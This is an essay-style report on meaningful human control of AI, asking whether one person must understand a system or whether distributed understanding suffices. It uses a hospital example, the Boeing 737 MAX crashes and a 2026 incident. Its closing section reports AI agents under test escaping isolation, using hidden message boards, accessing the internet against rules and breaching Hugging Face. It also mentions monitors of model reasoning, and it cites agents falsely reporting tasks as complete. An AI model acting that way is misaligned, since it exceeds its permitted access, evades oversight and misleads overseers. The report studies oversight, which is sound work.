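# Must one person understand an AI system, or is understanding spread across many people enough?

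## What has to be understood, and by whom?

Meaningful human control is the principle that humans, not computers, should stay in control of the important decisions that autonomous systems carry out, and should bear moral responsibility for them. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that researchers have since applied the principle to surgical robots, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis software.

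Nobody can meaningfully control a machine without some understanding of what it does. But different people usually design a system, test it, connect it to other systems and work with it every day, and each of them tends to know only part of it. Does at least one of them have to understand the whole system, or is it enough that somebody understands each part?

An invented case shows why the answer matters. A hospital uses an AI triage score to rank patients by how urgently they need care. The developer knows that the score comes out too low when one laboratory value is missing. The hospital's IT staff know that the data feed used for the score at night omits that value. The ward manager knows that patients with low scores wait at night. In this example, the error is large enough to give seriously ill patients low scores, so the hospital is making them wait overnight. Nobody knows this, because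 the developer has never seen the night feed, the IT staff don't know how the missing value affects the score, and the ward manager assumes that patients with low scores can safely wait.

### What a responsible person has to be aware of

Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility. The control condition requires that a person had enough control over what they did. The epistemic condition concerns the knowledge or awareness they need to be responsible for an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the epistemic condition with John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. Mary falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, or didn't know Mary was there, it seems wrong to blame him for the injury, because he did not choose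 to do anything he could recognise as injuring her.

John might need to be aware of up to four things: what he is doing, what makes it morally significant, what may come of it, and what he could do instead. Philosophers dispute each item, but the list is useful for the hospital case. When the ward manager leaves a low-scoring patient in the waiting area, she knows that she is making a patient wait, but she doesn't know that the patient is seriously ill, which is what matters morally about the act.

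Philosophers disagree about how specific the awareness has to be. Some think John must have believed that this particular kind of injury might follow, while others think it is enough that he believed someone might come to harm. On the looser view, the developer has a weaker claim to ignorance than the ward manager, since anyone who builds a triage score presumably knows that a score that is too low could hurt somebody.

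The condition also requires slightly less than knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, in which a man named Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman has no good grounds for believing that the powder is arsenic, so he does not know that it is. But his belief is true, and he is no less to blame. Partly for this reason, according to the article, writers on the subject tend to speak of awareness or true belief instead.

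Responsibility usually requires the epistemic condition, but not always, because ignorance does not always excuse. Suppose that John threw away the booklet that explained the button, or walked past a sign that read "Caution". Most philosophers would then blame him for not knowing, and therefore for what happened to Mary's arm. Some take a stricter view, on which he is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he was aware at the time that this was wrong. If he was not, they have to look for an earlier act that he knew was wrong, and the same problem can arise again. Others ask only what he could reasonably have foreseen, and a few deny that responsibility requires awareness at all. The fact that nobody at the hospital knew therefore does not settle whether anyone was responsible. Two telephone calls would have brought the three facts together, and it is fair to ask whose job it was to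 make them.

### The wording of the tracing condition

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the most influential attempt to turn meaningful human control into something engineers can design for. It sets two necessary conditions: tracking, which concerns the system's behaviour, and tracing, which concerns the people. To meet the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different.

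Tracing is an older idea in the theory of responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when the accident happens, yet his responsibility traces back to the moment he chose to drink, knowing he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person at two times to many people with a machine between them. They base their tracing condition on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible only for what results from a way of deciding that they have made their own. To make it their own, people must see that their decisions have effects in the world, and that others may react to them morally because of those effects.

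In its full form, the tracing condition says that what the system does must lead back to "a proper moral understanding", held by "one or more relevant human persons" among those who design it or interact with it. The authors spell this out as "at least one human agent in the design history or use context" who meets two clauses:

- (a) the agent "understands or is in the position to understand" two things: "the capabilities of the system" and the effects that its use may have in the world;
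- (b) the agent "understands or is in the position to understand" that other people may have "legitimate moral reactions" to the agent, such as blame, given what the system does in the world and the agent's own role.

Clause (a) is about capabilities and effects, and does not require anyone to explain the calculation inside the machine. A ward manager who could not read code might still satisfy it if she knew when the score goes wrong and what then happens to patients. Kozlovski points out, however, that the framework deliberately leaves open whether understanding a system means knowing how it typically behaves or requires an expert's knowledge of its inner logic, so that different fields can set their own standard. In some settings, it may be impossible to tell what a system can do without looking inside it.

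The phrase "or is in the position to understand" can be read broadly or strictly. The broad reading covers anyone who could have found out. The hospital might then satisfy clause (a) while the patients are still waiting, because the ward manager could have telephoned the IT department and the developer. The strict reading covers only people who already have the evidence in front of them and need only think about it, and nobody at the hospital is in that position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven lean toward the strict reading when they apply the condition to military commanders. They want commanders to have a sound understanding of the function, capabilities and limits of their weapons, and they warn that a system may be out of control if its commanders do not in fact feel that its actions are theirs. Later summaries vary on this point. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a 2026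 paper on AI systems that pursue goals over many steps, requires that at least one human in the chain "understands the system's capabilities" and omits the alternative of being in a position to understand.

### Many people, and several ways of being responsible

Any such condition faces an obvious difficulty, because a modern system has so many people behind it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Writing about government, Thompson (1980) argued that when many officials contribute to a policy in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the collective as a whole, because he thought both distort what responsibility is. He preferred to keep asking what each person caused and whether they acted willingly.

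Ignorance bears on the second of those questions. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson accepts it as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake is still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Thompson thinks investigators could take the search for responsible individuals much further than they usually do. But he grants that the search has limits, because a disaster can be far worse than the sum of the individual faults behind it.

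Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits the four levels at which she found it. First, companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions. Second, separate groups within a company write separate modules, often on top of code from elsewhere. Third, finished systems depend on other finished systems. Fourth, hardware can fail in ways that are hard to tell apart from program errors. The trouble at the invented hospital belongs to the third level, since the score and the night feed each work as their makers expect and the error arises between them. Machine learning involves still more people. One group frames the problem, another trains the model, another monitors it in use, and the model may start from an existing one that many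 people elsewhere built. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm through all this as a solvable technical problem.

When many people work on a project, it can be unclear who is to blame even if they all know everything about it. In practice their knowledge is usually divided, and Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, treats that division as the root of the problem. Developers know in detail how the software behaves, while managers and domain experts know who will use it and how vulnerable those users are. Judging whether a design decision is ethically acceptable typically takes both kinds of knowledge, and usually no one person has both, even when the organisation as a whole does. Knowledge can also be divided between organisations. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that depend on tools from outside suppliers, many of whom fall under neither of the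 main categories of provider in the European Union's AI Act, so that no participant has a complete view of the risks.

Some writers think that AI creates a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that this supposedly new gap reduces to the problem of many hands and the older puzzle of how groups act. If that is right, the hospital would face much the same problem with a badly designed paper form in place of the AI score.

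Responsibility here could be individual, shared or corporate. Individual responsibility falls on one person, such as the ward manager, for never asking what a low score meant at night. Responsibility is shared when several individuals each bear it for the same outcome. The developer, the head of IT and the ward manager might all be to blame for the delays, perhaps in different degrees, and each of them would then have to meet the epistemic condition individually. Corporate responsibility belongs to the organisation itself, so saying that the hospital is responsible in this sense is a different claim from saying that the three of them are.

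Philosophers disagree about whether an institution can itself be a moral agent. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, report that the prevailing view is that it can, though they themselves treat an institution's agency as ultimately reducible to that of its human members. Thompson finds the debate interesting but doubts that it matters much in practice, since a court can fine an organisation whatever philosophers decide. It matters more for the question of understanding. If the hospital itself is to blame in the way a person is, then presumably it knew something, or should have, and it is not obvious what that could mean when no member of staff knew it.

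### One person for all the parts, or one for each

The disagreement about understanding is at bottom a disagreement about the order of two phrases. Compare "there is one person who understands every relevant part" with "for every relevant part there is a person who understands it". In logical notation, with $U(x,p)$ for "person $x$ understands part $p$", they are

$$\exists x\,\forall p\;U(x,p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall p\,\exists x\;U(x,p).$$

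The left-hand formula is the core of the single-understander requirement, the claim that at least one human must adequately understand the system as a whole. The right-hand formula describes distributed understanding. It is true whenever the left-hand formula is, but it can also be true when the left-hand formula is false, as at the hospital. There the relevant parts are the three facts, and each has someone who understands it, but nobody understands all three.

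Whether a group has distributed understanding depends on what counts as a part. If "seriously ill patients are waiting at night" were one of the parts, the hospital would lack even distributed understanding, because nobody knows it. Counting every connection between the parts as another part makes distributed understanding much harder to achieve and much less different from understanding the whole. The contrast between the two is clearest when the parts include only the separate facts, not what follows from them.

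The wording of the tracing condition favors the view that one person must meet both of its clauses. "At least one human agent" sets a minimum number of people who each meet both, although "one or more" persons might suggest that several people could satisfy the condition between them. More than one person can qualify, but five people who each have a fifth of clause (a) do not add up to one who has it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also restate the condition with the words "at the same time". In their example, programmers know the limits of a weapon but do not feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. They still find a probable responsibility gap, because no single agent meets both halves of the condition.

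That case shows only that the same person must satisfy both clauses (a) and (b). It leaves open whether the understanding in clause (a) could itself be divided, and some passages point towards more sharing. The authors stress that an airline pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and they want designers to make sure each person along the chain can do their own task. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, a 2026 paper, accordingly describes the account as made for systems with many people behind them. But even there, the test is whether the conditions hold for *some* of those people. The natural reading is still that one agent has to understand the system's capabilities and effects, not just a share of them.

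The same idea appears outside this one theory. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) claims that every accountability framework since Roman law has assumed that, for any consequential outcome, at least one identifiable agent has enough causal involvement and "epistemic access" to bear responsibility. This is too sweeping as history, since strict liability, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe, requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control. But it seems about right as a description of how people usually think about blame.

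A third possibility falls between the two formulas. Understanding can be called integrated when every part has someone who understands it and the parts are connected so that what follows from them together reaches someone who can act on it. This does not require one person who understands everything, since the person who receives the conclusion need not be able to reconstruct it. One person's complete understanding does not guarantee integration either. A junior analyst might work out exactly what is happening to patients at night but have no authority to change anything. This is a version of a mismatch Thompson describes between people who know of a defect and people with the power to repair it.

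Suppose the hospital requires its IT staff to tell the developer about every value that a feed omits, and requires the developer to warn the ward whenever an omission distorts the score. The ward manager now receives a short message telling her not to rely on low scores at night. She can act on it within the hour, but she could not say which laboratory value is missing or why its absence lowers the score. If a different value drops out next month, she will again depend on the IT staff and the developer to tell her. The two sides would disagree about whether she now understands "the capabilities of the system".

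## Why should one person have to understand the whole?

With a one-line warning, the ward manager can protect her patients without knowing the reasons behind it. A defender of the single-understander requirement could accept that the warning helps and still insist that somebody ought to grasp the whole arrangement. Four claims support that view:

1. The same person must know what the system can do and know that they will have to answer for it.
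2. Preventing harm takes someone who is able and motivated to step in.
3. Some hazards exist only in the combination of several parts, so nobody who sees a single part can see them.
4. The people a system harms have a claim to an explanation from someone who can give it.

All four are plausible. The difficulty lies in getting from any of them to the conclusion that one person must understand every relevant part.

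### Knowing the limits and owning the decision

The first claim rests on the case of the programmers and the commanders. Nobody in it means to misuse the weapon, but the programmers think its use is the commanders' business, and the commanders have too little training or experience with the weapon and so overrate it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find that no agent in this case satisfies the tracing condition.

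Dividing the two kinds of awareness between different people matters because a weapon's limits give a reason to hold back only to someone who regards the decision to attack as their own. The programmers know the limits but leave the decision to the commanders, who would hold back if they knew them too. So the attack goes ahead, although everyone has done what they took to be their job.

Now suppose that a programmer tells a commander, before the attack, that the weapon confuses lorries with missile launchers on wet ground. It rained that morning, so the commander calls the attack off. He already knew that the decision was his, and the programmer has told him the fact he lacked. He still doesn't know how the weapon classifies vehicles or why wet ground matters, because the programmer gave him a conclusion without the understanding behind it.

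The commander might instead tell the programmer that they will both be held accountable for what the weapon does. The programmer then has both kinds of awareness, but he can't cancel the attack and may not know that anyone has planned one. This gives other people someone to blame, but it prevents nothing unless the programmer passes the warning along. So the case supports the view that whoever decides must know the limits that bear on the decision, which is much less than understanding the whole system.

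A defender can reply that one sentence covers only one limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a list from Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in this particular battle, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this just because a procedure tells them to. A commander who has heard about the wet ground may also trust the screen anyway. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists ignorance of the system and automation bias, which is too much trust in the machine, as separate ways in which control fails.

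This reply shows that one conversation is too little, but not that the general must understand everything herself. One item on Saxon's list is whether she "and/or her staff" could switch the weapon off at once, and no general will personally test software for tampering. Most of the list is work for her staff, who then have to report the results in a form that she believes and can use.

### Being able to step in

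On the same account, tracing requires that at every moment somebody involved with the system be "capable and motivated" to prevent harm, not just that someone can be blamed after an accident. This seems to come close to implying that a single person must understand the system, since people can prevent a harm only if they see it coming, and they can see it coming only if they understand the system.

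But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of "individual humans", in the plural, and stopping a machine often takes much less knowledge than running it. A mechanic who finds a crack in a wing can ground the aircraft without knowing its destination. Different people could likewise guard against different harms, each with the authority to stop the work.

The mechanic, however, has plenty of time, and any mechanic would recognise the crack as a defect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss collision avoidance systems, which make an aircraft swerve in coordination with others nearby. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to the system, but may override it, for example when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overriding theirs. To judge that, the pilot has to know what the other aircraft is supposed to do and notice that it isn't doing it. The pilot has no time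 to ask the manufacturer, so they must already have the understanding that the override requires.

Even here, the pilot needs to understand only the part of the system relevant to the override. How much one person has to understand seems to depend on how much time there is to consult others. The pilot has only seconds, while the ward manager has hours and can telephone people.

Assigning someone to step in doesn't make them capable of it. For cars with assisted cruise control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want evidence on whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to take over when the system signals them to. A driver who understands the system perfectly but has stopped watching the road can't be relied on to do so.

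### Hazards that no single part contains

A system can behave in ways that none of its parts does. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, takes this idea, called emergent behaviour, from systems theory, the study of complex organised systems. A change in one part of the system can alter what happens in another, so someone who studies only one component may find nothing wrong with it.

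*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives an example in which the parts are an AI agent's successive actions. The head of a research group lets the agent manage her correspondence, and it handles dozens of items an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as a full slot or a person she doesn't know. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice and their requests compete with older commitments. She would never have approved of this pattern, which isn't visible in any single refusal.

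This doesn't mean that somebody must understand all the parts. The group leader can find the pattern by reading a week of refusals side by side, without knowing how the agent weighs one request against another. At the invented hospital, people can combine the three facts in two steps. The developer and the IT staff together work out that scores at night are too low. They then tell the ward manager, who knows that patients with low scores wait. She doesn't need to know about the missing laboratory value.

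Those two steps work only if the developer and the IT staff think to talk to each other. People who don't yet suspect a hazard don't know which facts to pass on, but someone who understands the whole system might notice a dangerous combination that nobody had thought to ask about. For a small system, this may be a decisive reason to have one person understand the whole.

One person's ability to check how a system's parts interact shrinks quickly as the system grows. A system with $n$ parts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might interact badly. Ten parts make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and twenty parts make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Nobody can check all of those just by keeping the parts in mind, so a person who tried would need a method and probably colleagues.

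### Someone who can give an answer

People who suffer harm usually want someone who had a say in it to explain why it happened. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* bases its account of responsibility on this idea, which it calls answerability: an obligation to explain and justify what one did. A person can owe an answer without deserving blame. The paper also makes the obligation strict, meaning that it holds regardless of fault, because the person who delegated the work had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. A student who lost her supervision can ask the group leader why, and the leader owes her an answer even though the leader never saw the refusals.

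People who each understand only part of a system may be unable to answer a question about the whole. Suppose a family asks the hospital why their father waited all night. The developer explains what a missing value does to the score, the IT staff explain the night feed, and the ward manager explains the rule about waiting. All of this is true, but the family still doesn't know why anyone thought it acceptable to rely on the score at night.

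After a week of interviews, a single investigator might understand everything relevant and write a clear report. If that is good enough, the family's claim to an explanation is no reason for anyone to have understood the whole while their father was waiting, which is when the tracing condition is supposed to hold.

But although the investigator can explain how the harm came about, she can't justify the decision, because she didn't make it. If nobody considered whether the score was fit for use at night, the most she can truthfully tell the family is that nobody did. The family could reasonably have expected somebody to consider the question and be able to tell them the conclusion.

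In the case of the AI agent, the group leader's understanding covers the whole of the agent's use, though she doesn't have to know how it works inside. She is responsible for what the paper calls a normative agenda. She writes down in advance what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter, and when it must hand a decision back to a human. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She has to answer for whether the agenda was adequate to her role and whether her checking matched the risks, but she didn't have to foresee the particular refusal.

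### Pilots, targeting boards and design teams

The case against the requirement begins in the same 2018 paper, where Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft will allow him to do what he ought to do, or have others inspect it for him. If he skips the check and then can't avoid a collision, he is responsible because he skipped it. But if the fault lies instead with an engineer or inspector he has to rely on, responsibility can pass to that person. Designers also have a duty to build the aircraft so that a pilot's checks are not unduly difficult.

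The pilot isn't at fault for relying on others to understand the engines, so long as he had good reason to trust them. But individual understanding still matters, because when responsibility passes from the pilot to people earlier in the chain, it falls on particular people who should have had a proper understanding and didn't. If everyone in the chain did their own job well and the aircraft still crashed, we can't tell from this example who is responsible.

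Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, goes further in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. She describes an F-16 pilot carrying out a planned attack on a military compound. The aircraft is not autonomous. Before take-off the pilot receives a package that describes the target and gives its coordinates, the likely harm to civilians, the recommended weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. It is night, with cloud and heavy rain, so the pilot will probably never see the compound. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach it, the onboard computer suggests the best moment, and the pilot presses the release switch. Satellite signals then guide the bomb.

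The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. Article 36, a campaign group, has argued that pressing a button when a computer gives the signal, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", doesn't amount to human control. Ekelhof argues that control over the attack is spread across many people who act at different times, so asking whether the pilot has control may be the wrong question. She thinks we need to examine how the military organisation as a whole controls its decisions. A text from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law takes a similarly broad view, treating human control as the set of structures that people create to manage the conduct of war.

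The tracing condition requires at least one suitable person anywhere in design or use, who need not be the pilot. Ekelhof is surely right that a requirement covering only the pilot would misdescribe ordinary air operations, but her own research suggests where else to look. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) describes the six phases of NATO's targeting process, from setting objectives to assessing the results. In the second phase, staff analyse possible targets, check the intelligence and test each target against the law. They then present the targets to a coordination board made up of representatives of the forces involved and legal, political and other advisers. One commander, informed by the board, approves, rejects or suspends each target.

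The commander hasn't done the analysis, which can take many months for a complicated target, and the figure for civilian harm is other people's estimate. In this report's terms, this is integrated understanding, because specialists understand the parts and their conclusions reach a person with the authority to say no.

Ekelhof also shows how distributed understanding can go wrong. She quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that people absorbed in daily detail can lose sight of the objectives, until the work becomes "blind target servicing". Conclusions go out of date as well. A hospital used as a command centre one week may house local people again the next. And militaries are developing software to select the images and activity an analyst should look at. This selection can shape the choice of targets as much as the weapon does. If nobody understands how the software makes it, even the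 people involved, taken together, no longer understand the whole process.

A good procedure may not make up for a lack of understanding. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that states may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input in many situations, provided that they follow steps like NATO's and that humans still decide when and how to employ the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control without being close to the attack in time or space, and that rules about who is responsible for what are necessary. But they object to the assumption that existing procedures will be enough for any future weapon. A commander can complete every step and still misjudge the machine. Ekelhof's description of how targeting works doesn't answer that objection, because a process can deliver the right information to the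 right people without any of them understanding it.

Umbrello tries to join the two approaches. He argues that control exists at an operational level, where officers plan missions and select weapons, and at a design level, where engineers determine what the weapon responds to. A commander may have a kill switch and a live view of the weapon and still not understand why it acts as it does. In that case the commander fails the tracing condition, but the designers or programmers may meet it. Umbrello warns that separating the levels opens gaps in accountability, because designers don't learn what lawful operations require and officers receive a lethal tool they can't understand. He proposes putting the people who plan operations on the design teams.

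That is a practical way to get programmers and commanders talking early and often. But a designer who understands the weapon is in the same position as the programmers in the 2018 case, and may not feel responsible for its use. Umbrello also names the military institution and the state among the agents that might understand the weapon, although the tracing condition requires a human being. He concedes that planning may not be enough for weapons on the ground, where the situation keeps changing after the officers finish their work.

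### The condition in recent work on AI agents

An AI agent makes the problem harder because it takes so many small actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* cites a consensus paper from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, in Germany, which says that real-time oversight of highly autonomous systems may not be feasible and that guardrails set before deployment are a research frontier. The 2026 paper keeps the single-person form of the tracing condition but divides the duties. The provider must supply a system that people can oversee, the deployer must assign a competent overseer, and the person who delegates the work must write and maintain the agenda. The paper argues that this division makes many people responsible, where others have feared a gap in responsibility.

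They find a legal basis for the overseer's part in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires overseers to be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system. The word "relevant" allows for an overseer who doesn't understand everything.

Relying on an agent is also unlike relying on a mechanic. A manager can ask a human subordinate whether they see why something matters, and correct them if they don't. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that people can't reliably do this with an AI agent, so the agenda has to be explicit and the agent's record readable. A record of a million justifications would not count as readable, because no human could get through it. The record can also be false. In tests the paper cites, some live agents reported a task as complete when it wasn't. The paper recommends delaying deployment where people can't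 oversee a system properly.

### Which arguments need one person?

Only the claim to an explanation needs a single person. Someone has to be able to say why using the system was acceptable, and combining several people's partial answers doesn't explain this. That person needs to understand the whole decision, including whom they relied on for each part and why they trusted those people.

Hazards that arise from combinations need only integration, because the conclusion just has to reach someone who can act on it. The case of the programmers and the commanders also needs only integration. One person there must both be responsible for the decision and know the limits that affect it, but the programmers can tell that person what the limits are. Prevention normally needs no more than this either, unless an emergency leaves no time for consultation. The person on the spot must then already understand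 whatever they need to know to intervene.

The claim to an explanation supports requiring one person to understand the whole system if a justified overview of the decision to use it counts as "adequate" understanding. But none of the four arguments supports this requirement if adequate understanding takes an expert's grasp of every relevant part.

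## What has happened when everyone knew only a part?

A group can often manage without anyone who understands the whole if its members reliably pass their conclusions to whoever can act on them. Sometimes they don't pass them on, and sometimes nobody puts the facts together to reach a conclusion. Both failures occurred before two Boeing airliners crashed, and again in 2026 before AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. The supply chain behind AI agents divides knowledge even further, but the evidence there comes from interviews and legal analysis, not accident reports.

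### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two planes died. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs, a new version of an airliner that dates from 1967. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function new to the 737, activated on both flights. MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air.

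Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. They extended it to low speeds after flight tests showed that the aircraft handled unacceptably when close to a stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing's safety analysis covered only the high-speed version. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to revise the analysis. The review team, drawn from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, found no documented safety analysis of the version that went into service.

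Boeing also assumed that pilots would correct a mistaken activation within four seconds, when the stabilizer would have moved only a little over one degree. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA or the airlines. The Joint Authorities Technical Review points out that test pilots usually know which malfunction is coming. If anything, airline pilots could be expected to take longer, since they don't anticipate a malfunction on a routine flight.

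Different people at the FAA had heard different things about MCAS. The review team wrote that the information went in fragments to "disconnected groups". Boeing had described MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis, but important assumptions behind it stayed in Boeing's internal papers. The agency had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, which is common practice around the world. About 1,500 people worked in that part of Boeing, and the FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, but later delegated that too.

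Another FAA group, which assessed how much training pilots would need, was "not fully aware" of MCAS because Boeing had taken it out of the draft pilots' manual. The House Transportation Committee reports that the FAA itself approved the removal in March 2016. Boeing's request is dated 30 March, as is the Boeing document that the committee cites for the test pilot's result.

The airlines' pilots knew the least. According to the final Lion Air accident report, which the committee quotes, a crew unaware of MCAS could mistake it for the Speed Trim System, an older function that also moves the stabilizer, but more slowly.

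Some of this ignorance seems to have suited Boeing. Minutes from 2013 record a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, because presenting it as new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". Boeing later told the committee that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee accepted that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new, but found it difficult to know whether the later omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement.

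The danger came from a combination of one faulty sensor, software called MCAS that could push the nose down repeatedly at low speed, several cockpit warnings at once, and a crew who had never heard of the software. The review team found no assessment of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had analysed sensor failures, but only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It had already classed that case as catastrophic, so it didn't repeat the analysis when it added MCAS, and it never examined what a single false reading would do with MCAS installed.

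The certification rule didn't prompt anyone to look either. For a modified aircraft, it directs attention to what has changed and what the changes affect. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS had no effect on it, so the rule didn't cover how the sensor could affect MCAS.

The House Transportation Committee concluded that the chief project engineer of the 737 MAX had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The review team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal study of this new use of the stabilizer. The study would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose. The team made this judgement after two crashes, but its members were specialists in certification, and their judgement suggests that the right people would have found the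 danger if they had been given all the relevant facts together.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual on 7 November 2018, giving crews a procedure for a runaway stabilizer. On 10 November, Boeing sent the airlines a description of MCAS. The second aircraft crashed four months later, so telling airlines about the software was not enough to make it safe. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States on 13 March 2019.

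The House committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, which blamed both Boeing and the FAA. Republican members called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, but the committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the regulations were defective.

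The courts came closer to holding Boeing responsible than to holding any individual responsible. The US Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve the charge. Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Aircraft can be safe even when knowledge of them is divided among specialists. The letter introducing the Joint Authorities Technical Review's findings gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and no single person understands everything about those aircraft.

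### The tests that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities on computers it believed were isolated. No human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of who had noticed what.

OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents for many of these runs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using a message board to move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't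 need to stop.

On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one route to greater access and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The tests then resumed. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered, although one group of colleagues had seen the board about five weeks earlier and another had investigated it eight days earlier.

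The agents had a new message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI had records that would have explained the attack, but it didn't make the connection until 20 July, after another security alert.

It is less clear what the people running the evaluation knew. In an earlier statement about the incident, OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated". It was designed to be, but the team that saw internet access in May had evidence that the isolation didn't hold. OpenAI's August account doesn't identify that team or say whom they told. It also doesn't say whether the evaluators or the staff on call in June knew about the May observations.

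Outside investigators can't fill that gap. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a 91-page analysis on the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The public has to rely on the company's account of who knew what in May and June.

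Nobody seems to have understood the whole situation before the attack. The staff on call in June came closest, since they knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network. Missing information probably doesn't fully explain their decision to let the test continue, because they already had strong evidence that something was wrong. They might have decided differently if they had known that colleagues saw similar behaviour a month earlier, but that isn't clear from the published account.

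OpenAI also had information that nobody had examined. It runs automated monitors that scan the reasoning its models write out as they work. These covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in question. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident.

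The investigators also reviewed the evaluation and training records. They found that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack. Cheating and unauthorised communication had also become more frequent during a training run that helped to produce the main model involved. Someone could have looked for the unsolved tasks and the training trend before July, but could only have linked the unsolved tasks to the attack afterwards.

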